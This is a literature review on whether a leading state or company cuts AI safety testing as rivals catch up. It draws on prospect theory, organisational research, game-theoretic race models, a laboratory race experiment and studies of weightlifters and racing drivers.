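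Politicians might be different, since they are used to making decisions with serious consequences. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, tested members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. One task was a version of the "Asian disease" problem, which in its standard form describes an outbreak likely to kill 600 people. Participants choose between a programme that will save 200 people for certain and one that has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the same choice described in deaths, so the first programme lets 400 people die.

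The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* report a study of 154 legislators and 1,557 citizens. Among the legislators, 41 per cent chose the risky programme when outcomes were described as lives saved, and 80 per cent when they were described as deaths. Among the citizens, the figures were 36 and 71 per cent. Stressing the legislators' public accountability made no clear difference to their choices. Sheffer and Loewen's *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* also found that framing mattered in an experiment with 440 local politicians in the United States.

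Sheffer and colleagues also asked whether legislators would put another $100 million into a loan programme that had returned less than the government invested. Eighty-four per cent of 382 legislators said yes, compared with 71 per cent of citizens. The legislators may have had a good reason to continue, because they had read that officials expected the extra money to recover the earlier loss. They were slightly less likely to continue when that loss was $200 million than when it was $50 million. The experiment therefore shows that politicians like to continue programmes, but it gives little support to the idea that larger losses make them more likely to do so.

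*Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (Linde and Vis, 2016) found that Dutch members of parliament departed from purely rational choice in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people. An earlier experiment, *How politicians make decisions under risk*, similarly found that politicians gambled less over losses than students did. Vis and Stolwijk found that the Dutch legislators showed the reflection effect but were less prone to overweight very small odds (*In ‘A League of Their Own?’*). Giving less weight to small odds could make them less careful about AI. In the second choice above, a person who treated 2 per cent as exactly 2 per cent would gamble, while someone who exaggerated it would not.

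Linde and Vis also found that the legislators' reference point seemed to depend more on votes than on policy. A president might therefore feel a five-point fall in the polls as a loss and barely notice that the American lead in AI had shrunk by two months. Fear of China would then affect safety more if voters cared about the race.

None of these politicians was making a decision about a dangerous technology. The disease problem also gives exact odds, and its worst outcome is no worse than the one already expected. It shows that the way a choice is described can move elected leaders towards a gamble, but not how they would react to a small and disputed chance of destroying much more than they hoped to save.

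### From individuals to states

In the 1990s, scholars of international relations began using prospect theory to explain why states take risks. In *Political Implications of Loss Aversion* (1992), Robert Jervis argued that fear of loss drives states into conflict more often than hope of gain. If both sides in a crisis believe they are defending what is theirs, both may take large risks. Levy applied the theory to preventive war. If leaders take their present position as the reference point, decline looks like a sure loss, and a war that might prevent it becomes more attractive than its expected value would justify.

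Rose McDermott applied prospect theory to American presidents in *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998). One of her cases is the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, which President Carter approved when he was losing ground abroad and at home. Jeffrey Taliaferro's *Balancing Risks* (2004) comes closest to the position of the United States in AI, because he studies losses of relative power and prestige. He argues that great powers start risky interventions in distant regions to avoid such losses, and persist with them when they go badly.

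These studies are often persuasive as history, but they have trouble establishing the reference point independently of the behaviour they explain. If a government gambles, a historian can usually find an earlier, better position it was trying to recover, and if it is cautious, can say it had accepted its losses. *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making* (Vieider and Vis, 2019) criticises political applications of the theory for such rationalising after the fact and for using only selected parts of the theory. Neglecting probability weighting would be especially serious in AI, since the danger of cutting tests is mainly a small chance of a very large loss.

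Levy raised another difficulty in his own work on the theory. Subjects in laboratory experiments usually choose between a sure thing and a gamble, but in foreign policy every option is uncertain, and a risky choice may also be the sensible one. Carter might have ordered the rescue because he thought negotiation had failed. To show that loss led him to take the risk, a researcher would need evidence that Carter would have refused the same odds from a better position.

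A state is also made up of many people, who may use different reference points. The head of an AI company might compare the American lead with last year's, a general with the lead he was promised, and a treasury official with parity. Whose reference point prevails depends on who takes part in the decision and whom the president listens to, and psychology alone cannot predict that. Debate might correct an individual's error, or it might make a group more confident in a mistake its members all share.

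### What threatened organisations do

In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton examined how groups and organisations, as well as individuals, respond to threats. They argued that a threat has two main effects on an organisation. People take in less information, consulting fewer sources and relying more on what they already believe. Control also tightens, as a few people at the top make more of the decisions. As a result, the organisation falls back on its most practised responses.

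Staw, Sandelands and Dutton thought falling back on habit could help if the threat was familiar, because the practised response might be the right one. It would do harm if the world had changed so much that old habits no longer worked. They based their hypothesis on scattered earlier studies, from laboratory work on anxiety to accounts of companies in crisis, and did not test it themselves.

Rigidity differs from caution because it can preserve risky routines as well as safe ones. Under threat, a company that has always tested its models for eight weeks might cling to that rule, but one that has always released a model every three months might cling just as hard to its schedule. If its testers then found something new and alarming, fewer people would hear of it and those in charge would be slower to change course. On this account, fear of losing the lead would strengthen a good safety routine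 and make a bad one harder to correct.

Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) found that newspaper managers who saw the internet as a serious threat to their business were more willing to spend money on online ventures, but also more likely to run them like printed newspapers. A government that feared losing its AI lead could likewise spend far more on AI while refusing to reconsider how it handled safety.

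Other research on firms fits prospect theory better. Avi Fiegenbaum and Howard Thomas reported in 1988 that among companies earning more than was typical for their industry, higher returns went with more variable returns, while among those earning less, lower returns went with more variable returns, as one would expect if struggling managers gambled. But Joachim Henkel showed in 2009 that lopsided distributions of profit could produce much of the link between low and variable returns even if nobody was seeking risk.

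### Watching the target or watching survival

James March and Zur Shapira offered an explanation of why threatened managers are sometimes bold and sometimes timid. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), they reported that executives paid more attention to how bad an outcome could be than to its exact probability, but tended to ignore very unlikely outcomes. In *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention* (1992), they proposed that risk-taking depends on whether a person is focused on the aspiration level, which is the result they hope to reach, or the survival point, below which everything is lost.

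People who are below their aspiration level and focused on it will take more risk the further below it they are, while people focused on survival will take less risk as ruin gets closer. March and Shapira also expected people well above their aspiration level to take more risk, because they could lose some of what they have and still be above it. A country far ahead in AI could therefore also be careless, for reasons unrelated to fear.

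A simple version of the model shows how much the two reactions can differ. Suppose a leading power wants a nine-month lead and regards losing its whole lead as ruin. Its future lead follows a bell curve centred on its present lead, and riskier policies make the curve wider. If the power focuses on the target, it accepts enough risk to have a 20 per cent chance of getting back to nine months. If it focuses on survival, it limits its risk to keep the chance of ruin at 5 per cent. The table gives the standard deviation the power would choose in each case.

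| Present lead | Watching the target | Watching survival |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 3 months | 7.1 months | 1.8 months |

The two policies are equally risky at six months, but at three months the first is about four times as risky as the second, although the lead and the goals are the same in both. The percentages are invented, but this pattern would explain why two administrations with the same intelligence about China might behave in opposite ways.

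With AI, officials' choices also depend on what they think would count as ruin. Officials who fear losing control of an AI system would lengthen tests, while those who fear defeat by China might avoid extreme risks but still see long tests as a threat to survival. Rendall and colleagues imagine officials who accept a real chance of losing control because defeat seems worse, and these officials are just as concerned with survival. Concern for survival therefore makes a leading power more careful with its own technology only if it believes that technology could destroy it.

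### Telling the accounts apart

If Washington relaxed its safety rules after a Chinese breakthrough, any of these accounts could explain it. Under prospect theory, the decision would be a gamble to avoid a loss. On March and Shapira's account, it would mean that officials were focused on their target. Threat-rigidity would also explain the decision if the administration was already in the habit of loosening rules, and so would a purely rational calculation that a narrower lead made speed more valuable.

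The best test of prospect theory would compare officials who agree about the size of the lead and the chance of an accident but had expected different leads. If the theory is right, those who had expected a larger lead should be more willing to cut safety tests. Purely rational officials would not differ in this way, because past expectations do not change what each policy will achieve. Researchers would have to establish the expectations from documents written before the decision, or they would repeat the mistake of inferring the reference point from the decision itself.

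Threat-rigidity theory instead predicts that, as the lead shrinks, the records will show officials consulting fewer people, considering fewer options and extending existing policies. A frightened government that dropped its old approach and proposed joint inspections with China would be strong evidence against the theory, as would one that replaced a long-established testing rule with a risky, untried policy.

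March and Shapira's model differs most clearly from prospect theory when the lead is almost gone. If officials still regard the old lead as normal, prospect theory does not predict that they will become more careful as their losses grow. In its 1992 equations, multiplying every loss in a choice by ten leaves the preferred option unchanged. In March and Shapira's model, risk-taking should rise while officials are trying to recover the old lead, then drop sharply once they start to worry about survival. Records of their discussions at the time could show whether their attention shifted to survival before their policy changed.

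## What formal models of dangerous technology races show

A narrower lead makes speed more valuable, so a leading power might cut its safety margin even without any bias or bad habit. Economists and political scientists have used game theory to study when this would happen. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose.

In all these models of dangerous technology races, a competitor with more capability or speed has a better chance of winning. More safety lowers the chance of a disaster that harms everyone, but it also slows the competitor down. Each competitor decides how much safety to give up, knowing that its rival faces the same choice. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own choice.

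The best-known models imply that a leader becomes less careful as a bitter rival catches up, but that result depends on how much the leader would mind losing and on whether the race has a finish line.

### Racing with certainty

The usual starting point is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

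A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard stops trying to overtake when these are equal, which happens at

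s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses this level of safety because more would tempt the laggard to overtake, and less would add danger without improving the leader's chances. If Δ is larger than e, the leader can choose complete safety and still stay ahead.

At full enmity, a leader whose advantage falls from 0.6 to 0.3 cuts its safety from 0.6 to 0.3. At half that enmity, it cuts its safety from 1 to 0.6 after the same fall. In a tie, safety drops to zero at either level of enmity.

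This is the simplest formal case for expecting a leader that is losing ground to become reckless, but it assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so a tiny advantage rarely decides the outcome. On the other hand, the model may be too optimistic, because Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, as people who said "better dead than Red" did.

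### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the same contest. Two states have capabilities x and choose safety levels s, so that each has a performance of

k = x − s.

State i beats state j with probability

P(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. When m is 0 the race is a coin toss, and when m is very large the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model. When m is 4, a performance advantage of 0.1 gives a 60 per cent chance of winning, and an advantage of 0.5 gives 88 per cent.

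With h for enmity, state i's expected payoff is

s_i × P(i wins) + (1 − h) × s_j × P(j wins).

A state that gives up a little safety is more likely to win, but is also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The two effects balance when

s_leader − (1 − h) × s_laggard = 1 / (m(1 − P)) and

s_laggard − (1 − h) × s_leader = 1 / (mP),

where P is the leader's chance of winning. A state whose equation would require more than complete safety simply chooses 1. In a tie, both states choose 2/(mh), up to that maximum, so doubling either enmity or decisiveness can halve safety in a close race.

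The table shows the solutions to these equations when decisiveness is 4, enmity is full, and both states know each other's capability. These illustrative values were computed from the payoffs of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who report other cases.

| Leader's lead in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 78% | 0.15 |
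| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 71% | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 65% | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 58% | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |

The leader gives up half its safety as its lead disappears, because extra performance matters most in a close race. An extra 0.1 in performance raises a state's chance of winning by ten percentage points when the two states are equal, but by fewer than four when that state is already ahead by 0.5. The laggard becomes more careful as it catches up, since it is more likely to win and then face the consequences of its own carelessness. But the leader's loss of caution has a larger effect, so the total risk rises.

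If enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, a tie is safer than a lead. In a tie, both states choose complete safety and the risk is zero. With a lead of 0.5, the leader still chooses complete safety, but the laggard, whose odds of winning are poor, chooses a safety level of 0.82, which creates a risk of about 0.04. So in this model, a shrinking lead makes the leader careless only if the leader would find defeat bad enough.

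Nobody has measured American enmity towards China on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high either because two states are already bitter rivals or because the technology would greatly harm the loser's security. An official who expects AGI to decide the balance of power therefore has high enmity in this sense, even without particularly hating China.

Such an official may also think the race is highly decisive. If m rises from 4 to 8 at full enmity, a leader whose lead stays at 0.5 cuts its safety from 0.72 to 0.52. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could increase risk in this way.

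In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in an AI race the losing country will probably have powerful systems too. In a version where both sides can run dangerous tests, states tend to take less care, because each state's own caution protects it less.

### When the laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. In its model, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, holds back from deploying a dangerous technology unless it has caught up. If the two rivals are very hostile to each other and the laggard is fairly close behind, it gambles by cutting corners on safety to gain an advantage. The shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble.

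The table shows the opposite result, that a close race between bitter rivals is the most dangerous. In both models, the laggard seems to become safer as the gap closes, but the models differ on whether that improvement outweighs the change in the leader's safety. If the rivalry is as bitter as many American officials describe, the models therefore do not show whether China's catching up would make the world more or less dangerous overall.

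A laggard that takes big risks can also make the leader less careful. In the table's case with a lead of 0.5, if the laggard abandons safety completely, the leader's best reply is to cut its own safety from 0.72 to 0.50, and the risk of disaster rises from 0.39 to 0.75. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a democracy chooses less safety when it faces an autocracy that cuts corners than when it faces another democracy. American caution might therefore depend as much on how carefully China conducts its research as on how far behind China is.

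Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also describe risk compensation. When neither state is deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can tempt states to use them, which cancels some or all of the safety benefit. Better alignment research could therefore leave a worried leader with more powerful systems and about as much danger as before.

### A race without a finishing line

In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, each competitor chooses its level of safety once and one of them wins. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let competitors speed up, slow down and pause over time. They write about two AI companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

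Each company can advance at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g, below the companies' top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the most capable system passes the threshold, and the danger does not fall as the system gets further beyond it. Until a disaster ends all profits, a company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

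The two most important patterns of behaviour are racing and pacing. In racing, both companies always advance at full speed. In pacing, a company that is behind advances at full speed to catch up. The leader advances a chosen distance past the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. If the companies are level at the threshold, both then advance only as fast as safety research does.

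The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold just as harmful as the actual, changing rate does. The table shows the general conditions and an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Possible behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is stable; lasting joint pacing is not |
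| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is stable; constant racing is not |

In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where the leader is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold. If the rival will slow down once it draws level, the leader should let it catch up. But if the rival will race forever, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 from slowing down temporarily and 0.3448 from racing at once. This difference of only 1.5 per cent is enough to make a purely self-interested leader race.

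Fudenberg and Koh prove that a larger lead can make a leader keep racing when it would otherwise have stopped, but can never make a racing leader stop. This is the opposite of the lead's effect in Armstrong's model. A leader that pauses until its rival catches up gives up its whole lead, so it loses more by pausing when its lead is larger. If anything, a leader whose lead had shrunk would be more willing to pause.

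The models' results differ because they assume different kinds of competition. If there is a single prize, a leader overtaken at the end cannot recover, so a close rival is frightening. If the race has no finishing line, a company that loses its lead still earns profits, and it may earn them for longer if both companies slow down. President Trump's statement that "Whoever wins AI wins" assumes a finishing line. A government that expected both China and the United States to have powerful AI indefinitely would have more reason to accept a tie.

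### Whether the size of the disaster restrains anyone

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that must either race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and that pausing is completely safe.

If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. If they fear it less than they fear the rival's victory, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly equal. In some cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. A state that is well ahead may pause alone because it expects to win anyway, while its rival races to take advantage of the pause. So as its lead shrinks, a state that was willing to pause alone might start racing.

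*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that the size of the potential disaster does not affect the decision to wait or deploy. A disaster does everyone the same harm no matter who causes it, so the loss counts equally against waiting and deploying.

The models' results differ depending on whether a state's own caution makes a disaster less likely. If China would deploy an equally unsafe system a week later, an American delay would achieve little. With a longer lead, the United States might have time to make its system safe before China could deploy one. A shrinking lead could therefore weaken the main reason for caution, even for officials who fully understand the danger.

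Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared danger plays a similar role in decisions about sabotage. In the simplest version of Root's game between the United States and China, both would grow fastest by cooperating, yet each sabotages the other. Repeated play, the prospect of powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike all make the rivalry worse. But adding risks to the game that build up over time, such as misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

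### How much competition speeds things up

The models so far mostly show whether safety rises or falls, not by how much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives figures for three competing AI companies. In its model, they go from an AI that automates coding to one that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited the computing power each company could use to improve its models, with the limit set to maximise their joint profits, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 per cent.

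However, the 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then makes the commercial contest just strong enough for them to choose that amount. The model therefore cannot show that competition would produce an 18-month transition. The model does calculate the 69 months, but that result depends on the same assumptions and on a rule so strict that research gets only 0.06 per cent of computing power.

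The method does help separate the reasons for haste. With these inputs, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.083, while companies deciding together would accept a reduction of just 0.0025. Of the 0.083, impatience accounts for 0.0025, indifference to the danger imposed on the other companies for 0.005, and competition for 0.075.

The results also change with the inputs. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, a common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan averages over the orders in which the causes could be removed, and attributes 44 per cent of that reduction to the contest instead of 65. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 per cent, or the transition takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest can explain why the companies would choose the assumed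 speed.

One company acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If it cuts research to the level the rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the risk falls only to 57 per cent. Better safety work also has a limited effect, because companies respond by racing faster. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

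The model's three companies are identical, so none can be a leader losing its lead. The model describes rivalry in general, much of which could be among American companies. Gan finds that going from two companies to four raises the risk from 53 to 81 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the number of companies exceeds a threshold, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The American government could therefore oversee a dangerous race at home even if China had no AI industry.

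### What the leader knows about its rival

A leader can react to a shrinking lead only if it knows the lead is shrinking. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because they cannot tell whether skimping on safety would help. A team that knows only its own capability does not respond when an unseen rival catches up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut safety to win when they learn they are close. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, revealing both states' capabilities makes the race safer if decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous if it is above that. DeepSeek's release in January 2025 suggested that China was closer than many Americans had thought, which is the kind of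 news that leads states to cut safety in the model.

Mistaken beliefs about who is ahead can affect the risk as much as real changes in the lead. In the earlier case of full enmity, a decisiveness of 4 and an actual lead of 0.5, a leader that wrongly thinks the race is tied chooses a safety level of 0.50 instead of 0.72. A laggard that knows about the mistake responds with 0.32, and the risk rises from 0.39 to 0.54. If the race is tied but one state thinks it is ahead by 0.5, that state chooses 0.72 and its rival responds with 0.62. The risk then falls from 0.50 to 0.34, although the overconfident state wins only 40 per cent of the time. On these assumptions, a company that exaggerates Chinese progress to win looser rules increases the danger even if China has made no progress.

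Emery-Xu and colleagues give the American missile programme of the 1950s as an example of mistaken belief. Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress on intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. When Americans discovered the error in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case fits the question only loosely, because Americans thought they were already behind rather than losing a lead. The evidence also concerns how many missiles they built and doesn't cover how carefully they tested them. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after learning this, so fear of being behind cannot fully explain the buildup.

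Secrecy can also make it harder for rivals to slow down together. AI companies often use a new system internally before outsiders know what it can do, so Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to include a delay before each company sees its rival's progress. A company can then break an agreement, build up a lead in secret and profit from it before the other responds. The slowdown survives any delay if the danger is very high, and can't be sustained if the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, it survives only if the delay is short enough.

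The longest delay their condition allows depends heavily on the danger. With the figures from the earlier example, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the limit is 0.61 units of time when the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 when it is 0.6. Rivals who think the danger is a third smaller can tolerate only about a seventh as much secrecy. Outside evaluators working inside companies could help by revealing progress sooner.

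Trust in the rival's intentions matters too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which stopping is permanent. When competitors see each other stop immediately, neither will go beyond a definite point. Both may race until disaster is certain if they learn of a stop too slowly, or if each thinks it sufficiently likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster monitoring can at first make matters worse, because each competitor prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

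A policy of transparency could therefore make a leading power more or less careful, depending on what the leader learns. American officials may become less careful if they learn that China has nearly caught up, but proof that China has paused may let them pause too.

### A small lead and a shrinking lead

Most of these models compare leads of different sizes rather than studying the fear of losing one. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state with a lead of 0.5 behaves the same way whether its lead was 1.0 or 0.25 last year, and regardless of what it expects next year. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model does look ahead, but its rival can never move faster than the leader's own top speed, so the leader loses ground only if it chooses to slow down. American officials, by contrast, worry that China will gain on them even while American companies work as fast as they can.

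Extending the model with luck shows how that expectation might affect the leader's choice. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster is the winner's safety level multiplied by a factor, the same for both states, that reflects how advanced safety science is. A leader can deploy now or wait a year for the science to improve, and the laggard cannot deploy in the meantime. With full enmity, a decisiveness of 4 and a lead of 0.5, deploying now is worth 0.47 times the current factor to the leader. A patient leader that expects to keep that lead does better by waiting, even if safety science improves only slightly. If the leader expects its lead to fall to 0.25, deploying next year will be worth only 0.35 times the new factor. Waiting is then better only if the factor rises by more than 36 per cent, for instance from 0.70 to above 0.95.

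Expecting decline can therefore make a leader hurry before its lead has shrunk. This is Levy's preventive motive applied to the leader's own technology, except that the leader deploys early rather than attacking early.

But the same expectation can also make a leader more willing to bargain. The table compares the two states' payoffs with and without a deal in which both promise complete safety and each is sure the other will comply. The payoffs are again for full enmity and a decisiveness of 4, with no change in safety science.

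| Lead | Leader without a deal | Leader with a deal | Laggard without a deal | Laggard with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

With the larger lead, the laggard would refuse an agreement to race safely, because it would probably lose a safe race and has a better chance of winning if it cuts corners. Salib similarly argues that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently second. The laggard has reason to agree when the lead is smaller, because both states then gain from the agreement.

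A leader that expects to decline could wait until the laggard is willing to sign, but the leader's payoff from the deal would then fall from 0.88 to 0.73. The laggard would lose only about 0.01 by accepting the deal early, so the leader would do better to offer it a small concession now. This strategy depends on both states keeping their promises. Without reliable inspection, the leader must again choose between deploying early and waiting while its lead shrinks.

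## What experiments, contests and simulations show

In the formal models, competitors choose their best option. Real people may not, so researchers have also studied players in laboratory races, athletes and scientists in real contests, and participants in war games about AI.

People with a comfortable lead generally take fewer risks than the people chasing them, but the evidence is mixed for leaders with rivals close behind. Weightlifters defending a place attempt lighter weights, while racing drivers under threat crash more often and quiz-show champions bet too much.

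### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online volunteers to play two companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. When the game ended, whoever had gone further won 100 units of game money, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Players also earned a little in every round, and Unsafe always paid more than Safe.

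Only the winner of a race risked a setback, which would wipe out their earnings from that race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race with the 60 per cent maximum, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. A player who chooses Unsafe once, against a rival who never does, wins 110.4 units but has a 6.7 per cent risk of losing them, for an expected payoff of about 103. With the 90 per cent maximum, the expected payoff is about 99, so one Unsafe move is very tempting in both cases. But if both players always choose Unsafe with the 90 per cent maximum, each can expect fewer than 7 units. They would do much better if they could trust each other to choose Safe.

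Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that players' attitudes to risky gambles would affect how often they chose it. The results supported neither prediction. In the main analysis, which covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the figure was 64 per cent.

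They then looked for other patterns. This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because some patterns will appear by chance. The rival's last move was the strongest predictor. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe as if the rival had also played Safe.

The effect of being ahead was less certain. In an analysis that adjusted for each player's first move, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by 26 per cent after a round in which both players chose Safe. If the lead made no difference, the probability of a result at least this strong would be 0.048, just below the usual limit of 0.05. Without the adjustment, the reduction was 21 per cent and the probability was 0.113.

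The pattern also reversed when players had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The table gives estimates calculated from Fernández Domingos and Han's analysis with the first-move adjustment.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | 26% lower |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 19% higher |
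| Both players chose Unsafe | 23% higher |

Leaders who had just been careful tended to stay careful, but leaders who had just rushed were, if anything, more likely to rush again when they were further ahead. In a simpler analysis that ignored what players had just done, those with a larger lead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though chance could explain the difference. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its results justify. Leaders may also have been unusual to begin with, because the only way to get ahead was to choose Unsafe more often than the rival.

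A lead shrank when the leader chose Safe and the rival chose Unsafe. The strong response to the rival's last move suggests that leaders might then become less careful, as they do in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues when a laggard abandons safety. But the response was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe response by only about 1.3, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

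The rival's last move also matters in Fernández Domingos and Han's simplified model of the game. They compare players who always choose Safe, players who always choose Unsafe, and players who open with one or the other and then copy their rival. With the 90 per cent maximum, opening with Safe and then copying does best, because it rewards a careful rival and stops a reckless one from winning easily. With the 60 per cent maximum, opening with Unsafe does better. A leader's first move might therefore affect how careful both sides are later.

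Both players in the experiment had the same top speed, so leaders could always protect their lead by choosing Unsafe. No group had reason to expect that a rival would overtake a leader who did so. To study the fear of being overtaken, researchers could give randomly chosen players a head start and tell half of them that their rival will soon be able to move faster.

A setback in the game also harmed only the winner, whereas an AI accident could harm both countries. Players who were sure to lose could choose Unsafe without risk, which may explain some of the recklessness of those who were behind. The players were members of the public, with an average age of 28, competing for £2. Officials might be more careful with higher stakes, or less careful if they thought defeat would be a national disaster.

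### Leaders in professional contests

Professional athletes have more to lose, and weightlifters have to declare how much risk they will take by announcing each weight before they attempt it. A heavier lift scores more if it succeeds but is more likely to fail.

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympics and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared the same lifter's choices at different points in a competition so that differences in strength would not distort the results. Lifters announced attempts at least 1.8 kilograms heavier when they were in sixth place than when they were in first, a difference of about half the usual increase between attempts. The extra risk was smaller for lifters ranked below sixth and disappeared after seventeenth place, probably because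 those lifters had little chance of catching the leaders.

Lifters with a rival close behind but none close ahead announced 1.2 kilograms less than lifters with close rivals on both sides, while those with a rival just ahead but none close behind announced 1.2 kilograms more. These comparisons cover every rank, not just first place, but they suggest that people become more careful when they are mainly defending what they have. However, lifters took more risk when over half of their competitors were within 10 kilograms of them.

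Leaders also performed worse. When attempting the same weight, lifters were at least 10 per cent more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero think pressure is the best explanation, since tiredness accounted for little of the difference. A worried leader might therefore choose a cautious plan and carry it out badly.

However, a leading weightlifter can be cautious more easily than a country that leads in AI. A successful lift stays on the scoreboard, and choosing a lighter weight doesn't delay the next attempt. A country that slows its AI research to run more tests may lose its lead because its rival keeps working.

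Motor racing is closer to AI in this respect, because a more careful driver usually has to go slower. In *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) studied NASCAR, the leading American stock-car series. They counted the competitors close enough in the standings to overtake each driver, and measured risk-taking by crashes. Drivers crashed more often when more competitors threatened their position. The threat from below affected them more than the chance to move up, as prospect theory would predict.

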